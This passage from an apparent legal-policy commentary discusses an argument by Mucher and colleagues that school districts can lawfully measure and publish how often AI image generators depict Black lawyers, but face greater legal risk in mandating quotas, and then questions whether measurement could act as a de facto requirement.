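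Mucher and colleagues argue that measuring representation is legally safer. Courts have accepted tests for discrimination in housing and employment, and New York City requires a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools. These measures classify people by race or sex to investigate discrimination, not to hand out benefits. Mucher and colleagues also cite a 2025 Texas case in which a court declined to block a rule requiring platforms to disclose how they use algorithms. In a 2024 case, by contrast, a court objected to a California law that made businesses judge whether their content might harm children.

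On this reasoning, a district could measure how often each generator shows Black lawyers, publish the results and consider them when choosing a product. A demand that 20% of the lawyers shown be Black would be harder to justify.

The argument is plausible but untested, since none of the cases they cite involved an image generator. The point about racial balancing also seems weaker than the one about compelled speech. The Harvard case concerned real applicants competing for a limited number of places, and generating an image of a lawyer doesn't deprive anyone of a place. Measuring could also work like a requirement in practice. If a large district bought only generators that scored close to the Census, companies would have a strong reason to treat the Census as a target, even without a rule requiring it.
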